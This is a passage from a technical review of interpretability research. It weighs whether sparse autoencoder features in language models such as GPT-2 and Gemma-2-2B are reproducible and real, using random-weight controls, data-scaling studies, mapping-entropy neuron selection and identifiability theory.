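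A control experiment gives stronger evidence that the stable features are real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. These autoencoders could still get high scores from automatic scoring, in which a language model writes a description of each feature and tests it. Reproducibility therefore distinguished a trained model from an untrained one when automatic scores did not.

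The autoencoders in these 96 runs were all trained on the same text in the same order. They had to fit a billion activations with only tens of millions of weights, so memorisation probably explains little of the agreement.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Gemma-2-2B to compare autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The strict test required the encoder and decoder directions to pick out the same reference feature, each with an alignment above 0.7.

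| Training tokens | Same partner from encoder and decoder, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK | Strict match, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so it is weak evidence of whether the features have settled. The first column of percentages is also a weak test, because two directions can be each other's best match in a one-to-one assignment and still be far apart. In one matched pair with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6, the automatic descriptions were medical words for one feature and mathematical expressions and code for the other.

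Ghosh and colleagues prove that two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features under four conditions: they have the same objective, the data is enough for the training loss to approximate the population loss, training reaches the minimum, and the minimum determines the features uniquely. The experiments with planted features cast doubt on the last two conditions. Even if all four hold, the theorem shows only that the autoencoders learn the same features, and the minimum they share could still be the wrong "dog" and "golden retriever" dictionary.

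The reported agreement may also be somewhat too high, because the autoencoders may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents if the starting weights were different.

### Choosing informative neurons without labels

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, try to find the important neurons of a network from their activity alone. They record which hidden neurons are positive and which are negative for each input, and count how often each pattern of signs occurs. If they keep only some of the neurons, patterns that differ only in the others become indistinguishable. Mapping entropy measures what this loses:

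S = Σ p log(p / p̄)

Here p is the true probability of a pattern, and p̄ is the estimate from dividing the total probability of the merged patterns equally among them. Merging two patterns with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 gives each an estimate of 0.25 and adds 0.10 to S. Merging two equally probable patterns adds nothing. The best subset of a given size has the smallest S.

One test used a teacher network with two perpendicular neurons and a student network with ten, five for each teacher neuron. When the copies were exact, the best pair contained one copy of each teacher neuron. When the copies had an alignment of 0.995 with their teacher neurons, the best pair contained two copies of the same teacher neuron.

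With perpendicular teachers and Gaussian inputs, the signs of two neurons that match different teachers are independent, and all four sign combinations are equally common. Keeping both neurons therefore preserves no regularity that would be lost by dividing equally among the combinations. Two imperfect copies of the same neuron usually have the same sign, and keeping both preserves this regularity. Even for exact copies, the correct pair's advantage seems to come only from small chance differences in how often the sign combinations occur in the sample.

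Trained students had an alignment of about 0.999 with the teacher. The method chose equal numbers of copies of each teacher neuron only when it kept at least four of ten neurons, or 15 of 25 for a teacher with five neurons. This is weak evidence of recovery because, if each teacher neuron has five copies, a random choice of four out of ten includes copies of both teacher neurons 95 per cent of the time, and a random choice of 15 out of 25 includes copies of all five about 98 per cent of the time.

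The most informative neurons in a network needn't be the only important ones. Mele and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to tell apart two kinds of random pattern. Half of the neurons came to respond to small regions of the input and half to waves across all of it. Either half could tell the patterns apart by itself. Early in training, the method for selecting the most informative neurons chose the regional ones, but by the end it chose almost only wave neurons whenever it kept ten or more. Someone who examined only that final selection would miss most of the regional neurons.

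The method is more promising for shrinking networks. In this task, the subsets of neurons it chose classified more accurately than typical random subsets when they contained 8 or 12 of the 30 neurons, but not when they contained 22. On handwritten ones and sevens, the chosen subsets also did better than random ones, particularly when few neurons remained.

### From the solved models to language models

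The theorems about teachers and students rest on assumptions that don't hold for language models.

| Assumption | What it guarantees | Situation in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction | Alignment above chance must come from the labels | Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so unrelated features can align |
| One hidden layer | A neuron's weights are a direction in the input itself | Neurons in later layers read features that earlier layers computed |
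| A target that the student can express exactly | Zero error can prove recovery | No known network of the same form generated the text, and the error never reaches zero |

Recovery is still possible without a guarantee, as the GeLU neuron trained on a parabola shows. But the results that infer directions from zero error no longer apply, and the chance levels calculated for random vectors are too low, so a control such as a model with random weights is a better baseline than a formula.

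There may also be no single correct list of directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that some concepts may not correspond to a single linear direction. If a concept occupies a plane, any two independent directions in that plane describe the concept equally well, as in the test with 20 features in a shared plane.

An autoencoder is trained on a model's activations, so at best it recovers the features that the model uses. Those features may not match the real structure of language, and building better autoencoders wouldn't show whether they do.

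The best argument for expecting to recover features is that sparse features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a result of this kind for classifiers. Suppose that at most k features are active at once and that any 2k feature directions are linearly independent. If two different sets of active features gave the same activations, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero, which independence rules out. Random directions in 100 dimensions satisfy this condition for up to 50 active features. The argument shows that the activations determine which features are active when the feature directions are already known, but finding those directions is harder.

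Barez and colleagues describe a way to make that easier. If researchers fine-tune a language model around a fixed autoencoder whose directions are nearly perpendicular, the activations become sparse combinations of those directions and can be described in only one way. The model keeps most of its performance, but the features belong to the fine-tuned model, and the original may have used different ones.

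Unmodified models also provide some evidence of recovery. Half of the features in GPT-2 reappeared in almost every run, carried most of the useful signal, and largely disappeared when the model's weights were random. Pooling features from several autoencoders can select for such features, much as clustering neurons across student networks recovers their teacher.

The case against reading features this way is that autoencoders can score well without learning their directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained some on Gemma-2-2B with parts fixed at random values. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep an alignment of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Even if the model had as many true features as the autoencoder had latents (73,728), a uniformly random direction in its 2,304 dimensions would have an alignment of only about 0.10 with the closest feature. Training under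 the constraint could raise a typical latent's alignment with a true feature to at most 0.68.

The partly random autoencoders still scored almost as well as the fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may partly be in the lazy regime, where each direction would stay close to its random start.

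Editing a feature and watching the model's behaviour change can also mislead, although it seems like a stronger test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a known counterexample. In it, one component of the edited direction tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output, and the other can affect the output but is normally inactive. Editing the direction changes the model's answer through a pathway that the model did not use before.

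The evidence is strongest for common features that reappear across seeds and are absent from a model with random weights. It is reasonable to treat these as real structure in the model's activations, although an alignment of 0.7 between runs leaves their exact directions uncertain. The evidence is much weaker for rare features, because autoencoders mostly miss them even when researchers have planted them and set the number of latents correctly.
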